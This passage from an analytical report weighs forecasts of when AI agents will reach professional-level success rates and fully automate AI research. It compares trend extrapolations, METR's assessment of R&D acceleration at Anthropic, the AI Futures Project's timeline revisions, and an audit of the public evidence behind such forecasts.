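| Steady gain in log-odds | 46% | 71% | 87% | 95% |
| Steady gain in percentage points | 46% | 69% | 92% | Over 100% |
| Plateau at 60% | 46% | 57% | 59% | Just under 60% |

The straight line in percentage points passes 100% within 17 months, so it can't be right for long. Until then, it is hard to distinguish from the log-odds curve. Both reach 80% in about 10 months, but the plateau curve never does.

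Figures for the months between March and October would barely help to choose among the three curves, which predict success rates of 34%, 34% and 35% halfway through that period. OpenAI's earlier series, from January to July, can't extend the record backwards because it includes tasks in which a researcher stepped in.

By May 2027, it should be easier to choose between the log-odds curve and the 60% plateau, because their predictions then differ by 14 points, about three standard errors for a sample of 100 tasks. But a plateau at 90% predicts 68% for that month, too close to the log-odds curve's 71% to distinguish with so few tasks. An employer content with 80% could ignore the 90% plateau, but it would matter to one who needed 95%, because AI would never reach that level.

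Changes in the mix of tasks could also produce any of these curves. A larger share of monitoring tasks might raise average success to 71% with no change in the agents, and harder tasks might hold it at 57% while the agents improved. Impossible requests also keep the raw success rate below 100%, however capable the agents are.

The longer tasks are another reason for caution. On 4–8-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%, a gain of 0.18 a month. If both trends continued, agents would start doing better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones around December 2027. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the trends will probably change before then.

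### How far away the bar is

"Professional level" can mean very different success rates. The log-odds curve gives these dates for 2–4-hour tasks:

| Success rate required | Months after October 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | November 2026 |
| 80% | 10 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 16 | February 2028 |
| 95% | 21 | July 2028 |
| 99% | 32 | June 2029 |

The first row might be enough for a researcher who can spot a failed job in a minute, but a law firm that wanted to stop checking memos would need something closer to the last row, which comes more than two and a half years later on the same trend.

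Forecasts also depend on which tasks they cover. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the log-odds of success rose by 0.15 a month on both, the first would reach 80% almost at once and the second in about 17 months. A forecast for the average task would therefore be too early for an employer who needs every part of the job done.

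Raising the required quality can delay the forecast date even more. In the MIT survey, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. That gap is 1.4 in log-odds and would take about three and a half years to close at the survey's rate of progress, roughly 0.4 a year.

### The MIT projections to 2030

Mertens and colleagues extend their trend to 2030 for each of the survey's three quality thresholds. They project that the best models' answers would be just sufficient or better on 88–97% of tasks, at least as good as an average worker's on 85–96%, and better than average on 78–91%. Each range covers tasks of different lengths.

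The log-odds method gives a similar result. The best models succeeded on just over 70% of 1.5-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds each year until the start of 2030 brings that to about 93%. If progress ran at half that rate, the figure would be about 85%, which means about twice as many failures.

Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because they assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. They think progress might slow because developers may run into limits on computing power, and hardware and algorithms may improve more slowly. They also describe their projections as less extreme than some existing scenarios and think governments still have time to prepare.

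The term "upper bound" is too strong if progress has sped up since the survey's newest model came out in August 2025. At double the earlier rate of progress, success on 1.5-hour tasks would be about 99% at the start of 2030. The extrapolation also covers a period more than three times as long as the five quarters of data it is based on. Even a 97% success rate would apply only to self-contained written tasks.

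### METR's evidence of acceleration

The strongest evidence of a recent speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main conclusion. Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

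METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff mostly use the models as assistants. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the obstacles changed several times during the review.

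Anthropic's redactions make much of this hard to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

The assessment measures a slope, and only on clearly specified tasks, so it doesn't give a date for professional-level work. Halving the 10 months in the OpenAI example would be a mistake, because OpenAI's figures for March to October 2026 already include any speed-up there.

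ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that includes both a ceiling and a slope reading. According to his summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own, but the pace of development could still increase.

### From a faster slope to 2027

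Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. They focus on a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with an SAR would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

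All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached these forecasts after trying several methods, most of which extend a trend.

| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
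| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on what staff say about their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered such answers very weak evidence, since staff gave them quickly in informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

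Research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, is the hard-to-verify part of the forecast. Lifland and colleagues don't measure it directly. Their model estimates it from the overall pace of progress, without anyone judging research proposals. When they keep only the model runs that match METR's acceleration, AI in the median run has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

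Experts' direct judgments of AI research look less favorable. Expert reviewers clearly rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, and METR staff reportedly found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These results don't refute the inference, since Anthropic's unreleased models may have better taste than the public ones, but they are a good reason to doubt it until experts have judged proposals from the newer models blind. If taste is lower than the model implies, some other benefit of AI, such as faster coding, must explain the acceleration, and that benefit might not be enough to reach SAR.

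### Other forecasts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks humans are still needed for their better ideas and research taste, and that the rest will follow once they no longer are. He also notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

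Redwood Research's 2026 essay on software tasks, which predates METR's assessment, gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028. This estimate combines a slope reading of checkable work with a more pessimistic view of taste.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His main argument extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons, and he adds his impression that harder-to-measure skills, such as situational awareness, are improving about as fast. His later dates allow for some obstacle to progress. For example, models may improve more slowly near the top of the human range because there is less training data from people that good. He gives only an even chance that AI would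 actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability or date | Treatment of hard-to-verify work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Infers research taste from the pace of progress |
| thezvi | SAR | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | Expects the rest to follow once AI matches human taste |
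| Redwood Research's essay | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 | Judges that taste is improving more slowly |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 | Assumes similar progress, based on an impression |
| Mertens and colleagues | Just sufficient answers to written tasks | 88–97% success by 2030 | Uses workers' ratings of self-contained tasks |

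The milestones differ too much for a simple ranking by date. An AI could give sufficient answers to nearly all the survey's tasks and still judge research ideas poorly. SAR might also arrive before AI could do most other jobs, because AI companies have the most reason to automate their own work.

If AI's horizon in real work is as far below the benchmark figures as Naam calculates, a forecast that starts from the benchmarks could be 20 months to nearly eight years too early, depending on how fast real-work horizons grow.

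The main question in forecasting research automation is whether AI's research taste improves as fast as its performance on measured tasks. If blind comparisons showed that AI's research proposals had barely improved during a year of rapid gains on checkable tasks, Lifland and colleagues would have to make their dates later. If the proposals had improved as quickly as the code, the dates in Redwood's essay would have to be earlier.

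### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions to its forecasts show how unstable slope forecasts can be. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models had. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

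METR's estimate came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Eli Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. If METR is right, the December model had cut back the assumption that mattered most. However, METR's range starts at 1.3, and a very surprising result from a noisy measurement is often partly error, so a forecaster could reasonably have moved only part of the way toward METR's estimate.

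Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. If METR's central estimate is right, his forecast was also too low.

Other slope forecasts predicted that progress would slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. In November 2026, horizons on METR's newer suite were reportedly still doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, though the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

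Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of Anthropic's March 2025 prediction that "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The deadline hasn't quite passed, but according to McCandlish, METR concluded in November that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The prediction will probably prove too early, at least for work that depends on judgment.

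Ceiling readings have been least reliable for forecasting when people mistook a low pass rate for slow progress. The Remote Labor Index's low pass rate made that mistake easy in June 2026, weeks before its best score jumped.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made the more careful objection in 2025 that METR's trend didn't show that AI would replace most workers within five years, because success on METR's tasks isn't the same as doing a job. That still looks right, given how much worse agents do on OpenAI's real tasks. The essay also took METR's study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, which now looks weaker. Horizons would grow about sevenfold in 20 months at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, but they grow 32-fold at one every four months.

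In this small set of well-known predictions, forecasters who stressed what AI couldn't do often underestimated how fast it would improve on checkable tasks. Their forecasts for tasks that require judgment have been more accurate so far, but most forecasts for such tasks haven't reached their target dates.

### An audit of the evidence behind forecasts

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that the data couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit uses evidence up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events such as releases and test results.

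One way to forecast is to estimate how much capability increases with training compute, which requires figures for both from the same systems. Costa found both a training compute estimate and a METR 50% time horizon for only seven of the 62 systems. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, had no compute estimate. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. The AI Futures Project's model relies on effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic improvements, so its forecasters have to estimate an important input for the newest models.

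The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the audit's 71 substantive quantitative results. If METR's task lengths were wrong in some consistent way, all 52 could share the error. Costa calculates that the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources. Part of this concentration comes from how Costa chose the sample, since the planned analysis needed METR horizons. A collection built around workplace studies would have a different mix of sources.

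When evaluators replace a test, the measured slope can change even if the models don't. For seven models that METR tested on both versions of its task suite, each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a doubling time of seven months on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without an adjustment could mistake the difference for acceleration. Seven models are too few to measure the distortion well, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a distortion of 10% would take about 31.

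The audit is a single-author preprint and covers a selected sample, so its percentages don't describe all AI evaluation. Some forecasts also avoid the main problems it identifies. A trend over calendar time needs no compute estimates, and the OpenAI example uses no METR data. But that example depends just as heavily on how OpenAI chose and graded tasks, which changed between its September and November reports.
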